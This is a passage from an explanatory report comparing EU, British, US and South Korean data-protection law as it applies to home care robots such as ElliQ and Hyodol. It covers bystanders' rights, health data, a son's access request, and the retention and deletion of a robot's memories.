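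The maker cannot use the exemption in any of these cases, because the exemption covers only natural persons, not companies, and a maker's activity is commercial. Under the GDPR's preamble, the rules also apply to those who provide the means for household processing. Van de Sloot reports that Europe's data-protection advisers have taken the same view of connected devices, so a user's exemption does not change the status of the company that receives the data.

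Relatives and visitors in Europe have rights against the robot's maker, though usually not against the older person. Answering the robot's "good morning" is not consent to data processing, and the European Data Protection Board considers it highly unlikely that an accidental activation could be consent either.

### A legal ground for each person's data

Under Article 6, a controller needs one of six legal grounds for each purpose. If the user bought the robot herself, the maker can rely on the contract to process data the robot needs to work, such as the time of a reminder. For anything more, it needs another ground, such as consent that meets the conditions described in the previous section.

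The user's relatives have no contract with the maker, and the maker can hardly ask them all for consent. CMS concludes that the only workable ground for bystanders is legitimate interest, which requires the controller to weigh its interest against theirs. A maker has a better case if it processes speech on the device, removes identifying details before storage and deletes the data quickly. A robot can reasonably remember that Daniel is the user's son, since she will mention him again, but a growing file on his marriage and debts is much harder to justify. A city council that hands out robots cannot rely on legitimate interest for its official tasks, and would normally have to rely on a task that the law gives it.

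The GDPR allows processing to protect someone's vital interests, so a robot that finds someone unresponsive on the floor may send a picture and her location to the emergency services. CMS explains that this ground covers the incident but not the months of filming before it. For that filming, safety is a strong argument when weighing interests, but not a legal ground in itself.

A second law, the ePrivacy Directive, applies when a company stores or reads information on a device in someone's home. The EDPB explains that this requires consent unless it is strictly necessary for a service that the user has explicitly requested. This exception is a little harder to apply to a robot that starts conversations, because the user does not request each greeting. The natural reading is that she requested a companion that talks first, so the greeting and her answer need no further consent, but building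 a psychological profile from her answers would require it.

The board advises controllers to process the data of people who have not registered with a voice assistant only to carry out their requests. If the grandson asks a robot about the weather, the maker may use his words to answer him but should not start a memory file about him. If the maker discovers an accidental recording and has no legal ground to keep it, it should delete the recording.

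### Health data and the problem of other people's illnesses

For special category data, the controller must also meet a condition in Article 9. A home-care provider may be able to rely on the condition for health and social care, which requires the people handling the data to be bound by professional secrecy. A company that sells companion robots to the public will usually need the user's explicit consent. Legitimate interest works as a ground for processing bystanders' ordinary data, but it is not an Article 9 condition.

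When a grandmother tells her robot about her grandson's addiction, the maker receives health data about a man who has not consented, and none of the other conditions in Article 9 clearly fits. Read strictly, the article forbids the maker to store the data. The maker could point out that email companies hold millions of messages about other people's illnesses and few lawyers consider that unlawful. This comparison weakens as the robot's software does more with the remark. An email company mostly stores what its customer wrote, while the software may pick out the addiction, file it under the grandson's name and bring it up a week later. A cautious maker would let the robot respond to the remark without keeping a lasting record of the grandson's illness.

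Much therefore depends on which entries count as special category data, and two CJEU rulings have broadened what the term covers. In 2022 the Court considered a Lithuanian law requiring officials' declarations of interests, including their partners' names, to be published online. It held that publishing a partner's name involved special category data because readers can deduce someone's sexual orientation from it.

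The second ruling (CJEU, 2024) concerns a German pharmacist who sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon. A competitor sued him for handling customers' health data without their explicit consent. The German court was unsure whether a name, an address and an order could be health data, since people also buy medicines for others. Fratini (2024) reports that the Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, thought they were not. The judges disagreed and, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Prescription medicines and the GDPR*, held that purchases are health data if they allow conclusions about the health of an identifiable person. CEE Legal Matters' *Processing of Special Categories of Personal Data in the Pharmaceutical Industry* adds that the context and the reliability of any conclusion also matter.

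The table applies this reasoning to entries in a robot's memory. No court has yet ruled on such entries.

| Entry | Special category data? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Son: Daniel", with a phone number | No | It reveals only a family tie |
| "Daniel's husband, Mark" | Yes | It reveals the sexual orientation of both men |
| A surname common in one ethnic group | Usually not | The conclusion is unreliable, unless the software uses it to guess ethnic origin |
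| "Donepezil, 8 a.m." | Yes | The drug points to dementia |
| "Four o'clock, time for your usual" | Probably, for the maker | A visitor learns little, but the system links the words to a medicine |
| "No reply at 8:00" | Unclear | It is an ordinary log entry until the system uses it to judge her health |
| "Possibly unwell" | Yes | It is a conclusion about her health |

If a care robot records that its user is "possibly unwell", that record counts as health data under Article 9 of the GDPR even if it is wrong, for example because the user was at the hairdresser's. In a 2023 ruling on Meta, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. A maker therefore cannot avoid Article 9 by arguing that its software is only guessing.

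A broad reading of "special category data" would cover nearly everything in a robot's memory. A maker may then ask for one sweeping consent at set-up, and the user may stop noticing what is sensitive. However, a narrower reading would give a list of dementia drugs less protection than a doctor's letter containing the same information.

Recognising a person by voice involves special category data, while detecting that someone is in the room normally does not. According to Mondaq's *European Data Protection Board Issues Draft Guidance on Virtual Voice Assistants* (2021), the board's draft position is that users should be able to refuse voice identification and still get equivalent functions, and that voiceprints should stay on the device. The Stockholm groups wanted a robot that recognises its owner, which would therefore be subject to strict conditions. They suggested a password as an alternative,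 but this works badly on a device that people talk to because, as the board points out, the user would have to say it aloud.

### Notice, design, security and transfers

Article 14 covers people whose data came from someone else. The controller has to tell them its identity, what data it holds and why, and where it got the data, normally within a month. A contact whose number the user entered is easy to notify, since the first message can include the notice. To notify a brother whom the user only talks about, the maker might first have to find his address, and so collect more data about him.

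The GDPR waives the duty to give notice where this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The controller must then protect the person in other ways, including by publishing the information the notice would have contained. A maker could publish a page for relatives that explains what its robots may store about them and how to ask about it. This would do more to meet the legal requirement than to inform relatives, who have no reason to look for the page.

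Visitors who speak to the robot supply their own data, so Article 13 applies and they must receive a privacy notice when the robot collects it. CMS suggests symbols on the robot, a light that shows when it is recording, and a code that links to the full notice. The EDPB adds that people must be informed even if the device has no screen, and recommends spoken information. Few people would want a robot to read the full notice to every guest, but it could briefly say, "I'm recording while this light is on."

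Article 25 requires data protection by design and by default. CMS argues that a robot moving among people has to see them to avoid hurting them, so the duty cannot simply mean leaving out the camera. It concerns what happens to the images afterwards. A sensor can report "person two metres away" and discard the image, or a robot can overwrite its recordings every few minutes. Article 25 also refers to the state of the art, so the legal standard rises as technology improves. Once ordinary robots can recognise speech without a server, a maker that still sends every word to one will find that harder to justify.

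Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, so a company that holds health data about people living alone must meet a high standard. After a breach, the controller normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator, and it must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk. The EDPB considers it "very likely" that voice assistants need one. A care robot also handles large amounts of health data and has vulnerable users, so a maker or care provider would struggle to justify skipping the assessment.

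The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area. The controller needs a European Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately, standard contract clauses or another approved safeguard. A European robot built like the research head Kim, which sends text to OpenAI for each reply, would raise this issue every time someone spoke to it. CMS notes that the rules also apply when a support technician outside Europe looks through a robot's camera, even if the recordings stay on a European server.

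### A son asks for everything the robot holds about him

Suppose Daniel's mother has a robot in Europe and he asks its maker for all the data the company holds about him. Article 15 gives him a right to a copy of his personal data, normally free and within a month. He does not have to give a reason, as the Court confirmed in 2023 in the case of a German patient who wanted his dental records for a possible claim against the dentist. If a care provider is a joint controller, Daniel can ask the provider instead. His mother is exempt, so she does not have to answer such a request.

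Once the maker has checked that the request comes from Daniel, it should give him his contact details, the record of his video calls and the log of when he opened the app. It should not give him the entry about his mother's hip, which is about her alone. The maker also finds two remarks she made about him, that he has lost his job and that he takes money from her purse, and these are harder to decide on.

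Both remarks are Daniel's personal data. They are also hers, because they show what she thinks and whom she confides in. Article 15(4) protects other people's rights and freedoms when a controller hands over a copy, but according to the preamble, this should not lead the controller to refuse all information. The maker therefore has to review each entry.

Daniel has a good argument for seeing the accusation, because it may be false and may already have reached a welfare worker. His mother also has a good argument against disclosure. She spoke in confidence, she may depend on him, and she may have reason to fear him if the accusation is true. If she had written the same sentence in a diary, the household exemption would have protected it from any request. She told a robot instead, so a company now holds a copy that it has to search on her son's behalf. She is unlikely to have foreseen this.

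The maker should ask Daniel's mother first, with him out of the room. Her objection should carry a lot of weight but not be a veto. The maker could confirm that it holds a note about Daniel's job and leave out her words, although he will easily guess the source. If nobody has read or acted on the entry about the purse, the maker should withhold it, because Daniel loses little by not seeing it. If a welfare office has received it, he needs to know the substance so that he can respond, but the office should tell him, after checking that his mother is safe.

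This is a lot to expect from a customer-service department, whose staff would have to read private conversations to decide what to release. If they searched for "my son", they could send one brother's secrets to the other. Daniel can also ask the maker to correct an entry or object to it being kept, but the maker has no way of knowing who took the money. At most, it could record that he disputes the accusation.

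### What the EU's product and AI laws add

Three newer EU laws apply alongside the GDPR.

| Law | What it adds for a care robot | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Data Act | The user can get the data that the robot generates and have it sent to another company | Since 12 September 2025; robots put on the market after 12 September 2026 must have access built in |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Secure design, security updates, and reports of flaws that attackers are exploiting | Reports since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
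| AI Act | A ban on harmful manipulation that exploits age or disability; a duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI; stricter duties for high-risk systems | Ban since 2 February 2025; duty to tell people since 2 August 2026; high-risk duties later |

Under the Data Act, the "user" is whoever owns or rents the product, which may be a care provider. To obtain a client's personal data from the robot's maker, the provider would still need a legal ground under the GDPR. CMS explains that the Data Act gives no such ground for obtaining other people's personal data, and that data protection law prevails if the two conflict. The Data Act mostly excludes conclusions that a company draws by further analysis, such as a mood score, but the older person can still ask for her score under the GDPR because it is about her.

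The Cyber Resilience Act matters most for robots that are still in use after their maker has lost interest in them, because it requires security updates throughout a support period that is normally at least five years. It does not cover medical devices, which have their own rules. A robot could count as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose illness.

Under the AI Act, people must be told that they are interacting with an AI system no later than their first interaction, unless it is obvious. EACCNY confirms that this year's changes to the Act did not delay that duty for systems of this kind. The duty offers limited help to someone with dementia, who may be told that a talking doll is a machine and later believe that it is a grandchild, because it does not clearly require the maker to tell her again.

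Whether a robot is high-risk under the EU AI Act can depend on how it detects a user's mood. The Act lists emotion recognition as high-risk, but defines it as inferring emotions from biometric data such as a voice or face. Software that infers sadness from a user's tone of voice would therefore probably be covered, but it might not be if it used only a transcript.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. According to Addleshaw Goddard (2026), lawmakers separated this proposal from a wider package because the deadline was close. Parliament approved the changes in June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026).

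### The unfinished "digital omnibus"

The rest of that package, known as the digital omnibus, would amend the GDPR itself, but it is not yet law. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that Parliament should settle its own position in February. Negotiations can start only then. In November, campaign groups were still urging lawmakers to change course in an appeal published by LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026).

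Several of the proposals would affect care robots. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, which could have taken some recordings without names outside the GDPR. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states rejected this. They support using personal data to train AI on the basis of legitimate interest, with a right to object. The EDPB already accepted this basis in a 2024 opinion, subject to a three-stage assessment and robust safeguards, as CMS explains. But the ePrivacy Directive also applies, and in the EDPB's view a voice assistant's maker needs consent to take data from the device for any purpose other than carrying out requests. A clear GDPR rule on training would therefore help makers but might not remove the need for consent. A right to object does little for relatives who do not know that the robot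 has recorded anything about them. The member states would also allow some use of sensitive data in AI training and in biometric verification, subject to safeguards. Allowing it in biometric verification could make it easier to build a robot that answers only to its owner.

Daniel's request could become harder to make. EDRi (2026), a digital-rights network that opposes the change, says the Commission's proposal would let companies refuse, delay or charge for requests that do not serve only data-protection purposes. A son who wants evidence for a quarrel over an inheritance might get nothing. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus Package* notes that the company would have to show that a request was unfounded. The change would give his mother some protection, but only by chance, because it depends on his motives and not on whether she spoke in confidence. It would also affect a son trying to find out why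 a welfare office had begun to treat him as a thief.

### Where British law differs

Britain has kept its own version of the GDPR, with the same basic roles and a household exemption. In *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), an English county court found that a man had breached data-protection law with his doorbell and cameras, partly because their microphones could pick up conversations well beyond his property. The decision does not bind other courts, but it suggests that anyone whose robot can pick up neighbours' conversations may also risk breaching the law.

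British courts may take into account CJEU rulings made since 2021, including the 2022 ruling on partners' names and the 2024 ruling on medicines, but are not bound by them. A robot maker in Britain therefore has more room to argue that an indirect clue is not special category data, although that argument would be weak for a list of dementia drugs.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 affects care robots in two ways. It created a list of recognised legitimate interests, which a controller does not have to weigh against the person's own interests. One is safeguarding an adult at risk, so a company could more easily justify an alert about suspected abuse or neglect, though any health data in the alert still needs a separate legal condition. The Act also confirms that a controller answering an access request has to make only a reasonable and proportionate search. A company could rely on this if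 Daniel demanded that it search years of his mother's conversations for every mention of "my son".

The EU's Data Act, Cyber Resilience Act and AI Act do not apply to robots sold only in Great Britain. British product-security rules, in force since April 2024, are narrower. They ban easily guessed default passwords and require makers to provide a contact for reporting flaws and to state how long security updates will last. They set no minimum period for updates.

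## Duties in the United States and South Korea

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. Whether federal health-privacy law protects a robot's record of its user's medicines depends largely on who supplied the robot and for what purpose. South Korea has one general privacy law that covers both companies and public bodies. A welfare office there often provides the robot and reads its reports.

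### One medicine list, with and without HIPAA

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) applies to health plans, most healthcare providers and the clearinghouses that convert billing data between formats. It also applies to their "business associates", the contractors that handle identifiable health information on their behalf. HHS, the US health department, counts Medicaid as a health plan. No one else has to comply with HIPAA.

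In the invented week above, Ruth's robot records the water tablet she takes at teatime. If her daughter bought the robot and entered the tablet herself, the maker is working for Ruth and HIPAA does not apply to its copy of the record. If a clinic hired the maker to monitor its patients between visits, HIPAA covers the same entry. HHS's *Health App Use Scenarios & HIPAA* (2016) analyzes six such cases for phone apps, and its reasoning also applies to robots.

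| How Ruth comes to use the robot | Does HIPAA bind the maker? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Her daughter buys it and enters the medicines | No | No clinic or insurer is involved |
| Her doctor recommends it, and Ruth has it send him a summary | No | A recommendation does not make the maker the doctor's contractor |
| At Ruth's request, the maker connects it to the clinic's records | No | The connection serves Ruth, who decides what to send |
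| Her clinic hires the maker to monitor patients | Yes | The maker handles the data for the clinic |
| Her health plan offers it, and the maker also sells it in shops | Yes for the plan's robots, no for the others | The maker works for the plan in one case and for the buyer in the other |

When Ruth sends her doctor a summary, HIPAA protects the copy in the clinic's files but not the same information on the robot maker's server. A maker that sells both to organizations covered by HIPAA and directly to private customers has to keep the two sets of data apart if it wants to treat its private customers as outside HIPAA.

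Even a professional care provider falls under HIPAA only if it sends information electronically for certain standard transactions, such as insurance claims. A home-care agency that families pay directly might therefore not be covered.

HIPAA also gives Ruth limited control over her information, because a clinic or health plan can generally use it for treatment, payment and its own operations without asking her. In Washington State, the Department of Social and Health Services (DSHS) runs the Medicaid programmes that pay for ElliQ. DSHS tells clients in its privacy notice that it may share their health information to decide whether they qualify for its programmes. ElliQ's running estimate of how well someone copes with shopping or housework would be relevant to that decision.

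### ElliQ's two statements about HIPAA

Intuition Robotics says in its privacy policy that ElliQ's services are "not subject to" HIPAA, but that it uses its "best reasonable efforts" to adopt HIPAA's strict rules. The company describes itself as "HIPAA compliant" in the ElliQ customer FAQ on its website.

The policy's stated reason for its position is that the company provides a companion service at the user's request and on her behalf. HHS uses nearly the same words to explain why the maker of a consumer app is not a business associate. The reasoning works for a robot that Ruth's daughter buys, but it applies poorly to one supplied through a health plan.

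Washington State is the clearest test of whether HIPAA applies to a care robot's maker. According to Fierce Healthcare, the state pays for ElliQ through two programmes, Community First Choice and Roads to Community Living. DSHS (2024) lists both as covered by HIPAA. An ElliQ page for case managers presents the robot as part of a client's care plan, to help with daily tasks and health-related activities. If the maker handles clients' health information for the state, it is probably a business associate regardless of its general policy, though their contract would settle the question.

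Whether HIPAA protects a care robot's data could depend on which programme funds the robot. DSHS is a "hybrid" body, meaning that HIPAA covers only part of it, and its Family Caregiver Support Program and Alzheimer's Disease Program are outside HIPAA. Pluribus News' *As America's population ages, states are looking to AI* reports that other states supply the ElliQ robot through Medicaid or state ageing departments. Medicaid is a health plan under HIPAA, but an ageing department may not be, so two neighbours with identical free robots could have different privacy rights.

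An application for a care robot can start outside the health system. On ElliQ's *Check your eligibility now* page, Washington residents fill in a form that the company sends to the state's Department of Social and Health Services (DSHS). People who do not qualify for any programme go on a waiting list and get a discount code for buying the robot themselves. The company therefore learns something about applicants' care needs before the state has accepted them, when it is less clear that HIPAA applies.

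"HIPAA compliant" could mean several things. Robotics 24/7 reported the company's announcement of compliance together with news of its pilots with healthcare organisations. In that setting, the phrase means that the company has the contracts, security and procedures a clinic's contractor needs. It could also mean that the company chooses to treat every customer's data that way. A private buyer will more likely think that federal health-privacy law protects her, but according to the policy it does not.

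Both statements can be true, since a company can follow rules that do not bind it. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, warns that claims of HIPAA compliance may deceive consumers, even when HIPAA does not cover the company. Only the civil rights office at HHS can determine whether a company complies with HIPAA. Whether ElliQ's claim is deceptive would depend on what the company actually does and how ordinary buyers understand the phrase.

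### What a user could enforce

Patients cannot sue under HIPAA itself, but they can complain to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which can investigate the clinic or its contractor. If a patient's daughter bought the robot, HHS would have no power over its maker under HIPAA.

Ruth would then have to rely on the company's own promises. Its policy offers her several rights modelled on HIPAA, such as notice of a breach and a list of certain disclosures. A court might enforce these as part of the contract, but the company promises only its "best reasonable efforts", so Ruth would need evidence about its internal procedures to show that it had not tried hard enough.

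Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Terms of Use* (2023) applies New York law and sends disputes to the courts in New York City. It caps the company's liability at the amount the user paid in the previous three months or $1, whichever is higher. The cap would be $120 to $180 for a user who pays $40 to $60 a month, and $1 for a Medicaid client who pays nothing.

The cap applies only as far as the law permits, and the terms preserve consumer rights that a contract cannot remove. New York's consumer-protection statute, for example, lets people sue over deceptive practices for their actual loss or $50, whichever is greater. For such a claim, the website's flat statement, "HIPAA compliant," may be more useful to Ruth than the policy's careful wording, because it is a statement of fact that she could try to prove false.

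### What the Federal Trade Commission adds

The FTC can act against companies that HIPAA does not cover. In its case against the online therapy company BetterHelp, the FTC objected to the company's implied claim that it complied with HIPAA. According to Proskauer, the complaint alleged that no government agency or other outside body had reviewed the company's practices. BetterHelp agreed to pay consumers $7.8 million.

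The FTC also warns that a company can deceive people by leaving out an important fact about how it uses health data, even if the fact is buried in a long policy. It adds that reserving the right to change a policy does not count as users' consent to major changes affecting data the company already holds. Intuition Robotics' policy treats continued use of the robot as acceptance of changes, with seven days' notice of substantial ones. That may be enough for minor changes, but it would be a weak basis for using old conversations for a new purpose.

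The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has taken action over recordings made at home. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over allegations that it kept children's Alexa voice recordings too long and failed to honour deletion requests. Its doorbell company, Ring, agreed to pay $5.8 million over allegations that staff had been able to watch customers' private videos. The FTC also required both companies to delete models or algorithms built on data they should not have used. Losing such software could be a severe penalty for a care-robot maker, because conversation software is a large part of its product.

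The FTC's most similar case to one about a home robot was against Apitor, which makes programmable toy robots. In September 2025, the FTC accused Apitor of letting another company collect children's locations through the robots' app without their parents' consent. The case relied on a federal law that protects children under 13, as did much of the Alexa case. No equivalent federal law covers an adult with dementia, so the FTC would have to show that a care robot's maker had deceived its users or treated them unfairly.

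A separate regulation, the FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule*, applies after a data breach. The rule, which the commission amended in 2024, covers companies outside HIPAA that hold "personal health records". These are electronic records that can draw health information from several sources and are managed mainly for the individual. According to Carlton Fields' *4 Tips for Health Tech Apps*, the health services covered include internet-connected devices that track medicines, sleep or mental health.

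A privately bought ElliQ appears to fall under the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule because it can draw health information from the user, her doctor and linked devices. In its terms of use, the company denies being a healthcare provider, but the FTC defines that term more broadly for this rule than most people would expect.

After a breach of unsecured data, the company must notify the people affected within 60 days. It must also notify the FTC and, if the breach affects at least 500 residents of a state, the media. Information encrypted to the required standard does not count as unsecured. Breaches include disclosures that the user did not authorise, as well as break-ins. GoodRx, which offers discounts on medicines, paid a $1.5 million penalty after allegedly passing customers' health information to advertising platforms such as Facebook and Google. The maker of Premom, a fertility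 app, paid $100,000. The maximum penalty is now about $53,000 per violation, according to *What to Expect from New FTC Leadership on Digital Health Care*.

This protection still applies, although news reports in September 2026 covered the FTC's withdrawal of a 2021 statement that had applied the rule to health apps and connected devices. MLex's *US FTC withdraws Health Breach Notification Rule policy statement* (2026) reports that the FTC called the statement "obsolete". ASHE's *FTC rescinds policy statement extending breach notification rule to apps* explains that the commission considered it superseded by the 2024 amendments, which remain in force. It is less certain how eagerly the FTC will enforce them. Republican commissioners had dissented from expanding the rule. The vote to withdraw the statement was unanimous, as CyberScoop reported, but President Trump had already dismissed the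 Democratic commissioners.

The rule requires companies to report unauthorised disclosures. It does not limit how much a robot may collect in the first place.

### Washington's My Health My Data Act

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, covers information that identifies a person's past, present or future health. This includes medicines, symptoms and conclusions about health that software draws from non-health data. If a care robot recorded that someone was "possibly unwell" because of a missed greeting, that record would therefore count as health information.

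A company needs a person's consent to collect such data unless it needs the data for a product or service the person has requested. It needs separate consent to share the data for other purposes, and a signed authorisation to sell it. Accepting general terms of use is not valid consent. Ruth's robot could store details of her tablet for the reminder she asked for, but the company would have to ask her specifically, and she would have to agree clearly, before it collected a mood score for its research. She could also ask for a list of the outside companies that received her data. If the company broke the law and harmed her, she could sue under the state's consumer-protection statute.

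The Act does not apply to information that HIPAA protects, or to contractors processing data for a government agency. A Washington woman who buys ElliQ herself may therefore have more control over her data than a Medicaid client. HIPAA requires the state and its contractors to handle the client's record carefully, but lets them use it for her care and their own administration without the consent a private company would need from the buyer.

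Protection is less consistent elsewhere. Nevada has a similar health-data law, but individuals cannot sue under it. About twenty states have general privacy laws. Most of these require consent for sensitive data such as a diagnosis but leave enforcement to officials, and many apply only to companies above a certain size. California's law gives residents the right to see and delete their data. Intuition Robotics tells Californians that they "may" have these rights, which is accurate because the law covers only companies that meet its size thresholds.

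### What American law gives relatives

HIPAA gives relatives little protection. If Ruth tells her clinic that her brother has Parkinson's disease, the note becomes part of her own medical record. She can ask to see or correct it, but he cannot. The same would apply if a clinic's robot passed on her remark. The FTC's breach rule also offers him little, because it covers information that a person provides or that someone else provides on that person's behalf, and Ruth was not acting for her brother when she mentioned his illness.

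Washington's Act gives relatives much more protection, perhaps more than legislators intended. It covers people who live in the state or whose health data a company collects there, even if they are not customers. If a grandmother in Seattle tells her robot about her grandson's addiction, the company would, on a strict reading, need his consent to keep the information, because he has not requested a service from it. The GDPR creates much the same difficulty with information about other people's illnesses. Washington's courts have not yet resolved the question for companion robots.

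Laws on recording may help visitors. Washington and California generally require everyone in a private conversation to agree to a recording. A visitor who talks to the robot while its light is on has some warning, but one talking to her friend in the background may have none. Apple, which denied wrongdoing, agreed to pay $95 million to settle claims that its assistant Siri had recorded private conversations after activating by mistake. The settlement covered people who owned or had bought Siri devices, so a guest recorded only by someone else's device would have received nothing.

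Daniel never accepted ElliQ's terms, so he isn't bound by their cap on damages or their New York courts clause. But if he sued, his mother could have to pay. Under the 2023 terms, users agree to cover the company's costs if a claim arises from their violation of someone else's privacy, and the company could argue that she violated Daniel's when she told the robot he had lost his job. A court might well refuse to make an older woman pay for confiding in a machine designed to encourage conversation. Still, the clause gives Daniel a reason to hesitate, and few users will have noticed it.

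### Hyodol and the welfare office

In South Korea, the robot's reports often go to a welfare worker. Hyodol's monitoring service can also alert staff when the doll's motion sensor detects no movement for a long time.

This can be very useful to a social worker with many clients living alone, because she can call the one who slept badly and mentioned chest pain. But the social worker may also help decide what other support that client receives, which gives the client a reason to sound better or worse than they are. Relatives may also receive some of the information.

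South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act applies to public bodies, companies and individuals who process personal information in the course of their work. It therefore does not cover a daughter who only checks on her mother, and European law usually does not either. The Act treats health information as sensitive. Under Article 23, an organisation may process such information only if a law requires or permits it, or if the person consents to this separately from any other processing. Since September 2024, the rules under the Act have also required that people be free to decide whether to consent.

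Article 16 addresses the "all or nothing" offer. An organisation may not refuse someone a service because she declines to provide more than the minimum information it needs, and it must prove what that minimum is. Suppose a woman wants the doll's songs and medicine reminders but does not want anyone to hear recordings of her. The doll can sing without sending recordings to a social worker, so she has a good case. The welfare centre could reply that its scheme exists to check on isolated people and that the doll is only the means. That purpose would more easily justify collecting a signal that she is up and about than recordings of what she said.

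### Who is working for whom under Korean law

Korean law distinguishes outsourcing data processing from providing data to a third party. A city can let a contractor process personal information on its behalf under a written contract, as long as it supervises the contractor and discloses the arrangement. If the recipient wants the data for its own purposes, the city normally needs the person's consent and must tell them who will receive which data, why and for how long.

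South Korea's Supreme Court explained in 2017 that whether a company receiving personal data counts as a contractor depends on whose purpose and benefit the transfer serves. The case concerned the supermarket chain Homeplus, which had sold customers' details to insurers. When Hyodol's maker prepares a report for a welfare centre, it is probably a contractor. When it trains its chatbot on the recordings, it benefits itself, so a contract with the city would not be enough, and it would need separate consent from the user or another legal basis.

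A 2021 case suggests how specific that consent must be. The Personal Information Protection Commission, the national regulator, fined Scatter Lab about 103 million won, then roughly $90,000. The company had trained a chatbot called Iruda on private KakaoTalk messages that people had submitted to its other apps, one of which analysed their relationships. Its terms mentioned developing new services, but the commission found that users could not have expected from this wording that their messages would be used to train a chatbot.

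Hyodol's position is better than Scatter Lab's in one respect, because it trains the doll's chatbot on recordings from the doll's own users, who might more readily expect this. But the recordings contain health information, and many of the speakers are old and may not know what training a chatbot involves, so a line about "improving our services" would probably not be enough. The doll also uses ChatGPT, so the rules on overseas transfers apply if conversations leave the country.

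Korean rules written for robots focus on cameras in public places, such as those on delivery robots and drones, so they matter little for a robot doll used at home. The commission's 2025 guidance on generative AI is more relevant because it covers reusing customers' data to train AI. Since January 2026, a separate law, the AI Basic Act, has required companies to tell people in advance that a product uses generative AI.

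South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act protects any identifiable living person, so relatives have rights even if they don't use the robot doll. A son can ask the organisation what information it holds about him and where it got it. The organisation normally has ten days to respond, but it can refuse if disclosure could endanger someone or unfairly harm another person's interests. This exception could protect a mother who has told her doll that her son takes her money. If the son sues over a violation that harmed him, the organisation must prove that it was not at fault, so he does not have to find internal evidence of fault, as a claimant in New York would.

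### A week of sleep and medicine data in four settings

The table follows the same record, Ruth's water tablet and her movements at night, through four ways of supplying the robot.

| | US, family buys it | US, clinic supplies it | South Korea, welfare centre supplies it | EU, home-care provider supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | FTC rules and state law | HIPAA | Personal Information Protection Act | GDPR |
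| Permission to collect | The maker's terms; in Washington, consent for anything beyond the service requested | None needed for treatment, payment and operations | Separate consent for health data, or a law that allows it | A legal ground and a condition for health data |
| Training the maker's software | Possible if it fits the maker's promises and state law | Only as HIPAA and the clinic's contract allow | Needs its own legal basis | Needs its own legal ground and condition |
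| Notice after a breach | Usually within 60 days to Ruth | Within 60 days to Ruth | Normally within 72 hours to Ruth | Normally within 72 hours to the regulator; to Ruth if the risk is high |
| Who can take action | The FTC and state officials; Ruth under some state laws | HHS; Ruth cannot sue under HIPAA | The regulator, or Ruth in court | The regulator, or Ruth in court |

In the last three settings, provided the organisation has met the conditions in the table, a professional involved in Ruth's care can lawfully see that she was up at 2:40 on Thursday morning, and Ruth may well be glad of this.

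The laws differ more if someone uses the same week's record against her. Suppose an office that pays for her care concludes from the record that she needs less help, or that she can no longer live alone. In the American health system, deciding eligibility can count as an ordinary use of her information. A Korean or European office that collected the data to check on her safety would have to show that the new use was compatible with that purpose, or find a separate legal basis for it. The Korean office also could not have denied her the doll for refusing to share her sleep data, unless it could prove that it needed the data.

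## How long the data is kept and how it is deleted

An office can use Ruth's sleep record against her only while somebody still holds it. Leaks, awkward disclosures and uses that nobody agreed to also depend on somebody holding the data, so a shorter retention period reduces most of the risks described so far, although losing some facts is dangerous.

### Forgetting, deletion and anonymisation

A robot can forget information, in the sense that it no longer mentions it, while the company still holds a copy. The company has deleted the information only when no readable copy remains. Anonymisation keeps the data but removes any reasonable way of linking it to a person, so the GDPR no longer applies to it.

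Forgetting is easy to observe, but it is poor evidence of deletion. The robot head Kim, for example, gives old entries less weight without deleting them. *FSFM* (Gu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes passive decay, in which old memories gradually fall out of use, from active deletion, which a user can request. If a user asks her robot about her son's job and it has no answer, she cannot tell whether the information was deleted or has only fallen out of use.

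Conversations are much harder to anonymise than figures. An average such as "Users hear four reminders a day" identifies nobody, but a remark such as "My son lost his job at the cannery the week after his wedding" could identify the son to many people in his town, even without his name. Replacing his name with a code does not anonymise the remark either, because the GDPR still treats coded data as personal if someone could reasonably trace it back to him.

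Intuition Robotics reserves the right to keep ElliQ users' data in "an aggregated and anonymized format" after the normal retention period. It may also share anonymised information with research groups, universities and advertisers. Transcripts with the names removed could still reveal a lot about a user, while totals for thousands of users would reveal little about any of them.

### "Forget what I said about Daniel"

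Suppose Daniel's mother regrets telling her robot that he has lost his job, and says, "Forget what I said about Daniel." The robot should ask whether she means only the news about his job or everything it has stored about him, because if it deletes everything, it can no longer ring him for her. If somebody else is in the room, it should ask without mentioning the job.

The software then has to find every copy. The table follows the sentence through a robot with all the kinds of memory described earlier.

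| Copy | What it may hold | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Her exact words | Deleting the sentence and any later conversation that repeats it |
| Summary | "Worried about her son's work" | Rewriting the summary without that line |
| Profile | "Son: Daniel, unemployed" | Deleting the job but keeping his name and number |
| Search index | Numbers computed from the sentence | Deleting the entry and overwriting the old index file |
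| Backup | All of the above, as they stood last night | Overwriting the backup or destroying its encryption key |
| Carer's app | An alert that she is sleeping badly and worried | Withdrawing the alert, though a relative may have a screenshot |
| Trained model | Possibly a phrase or pattern from the sentence | Usually, retraining the model without it |

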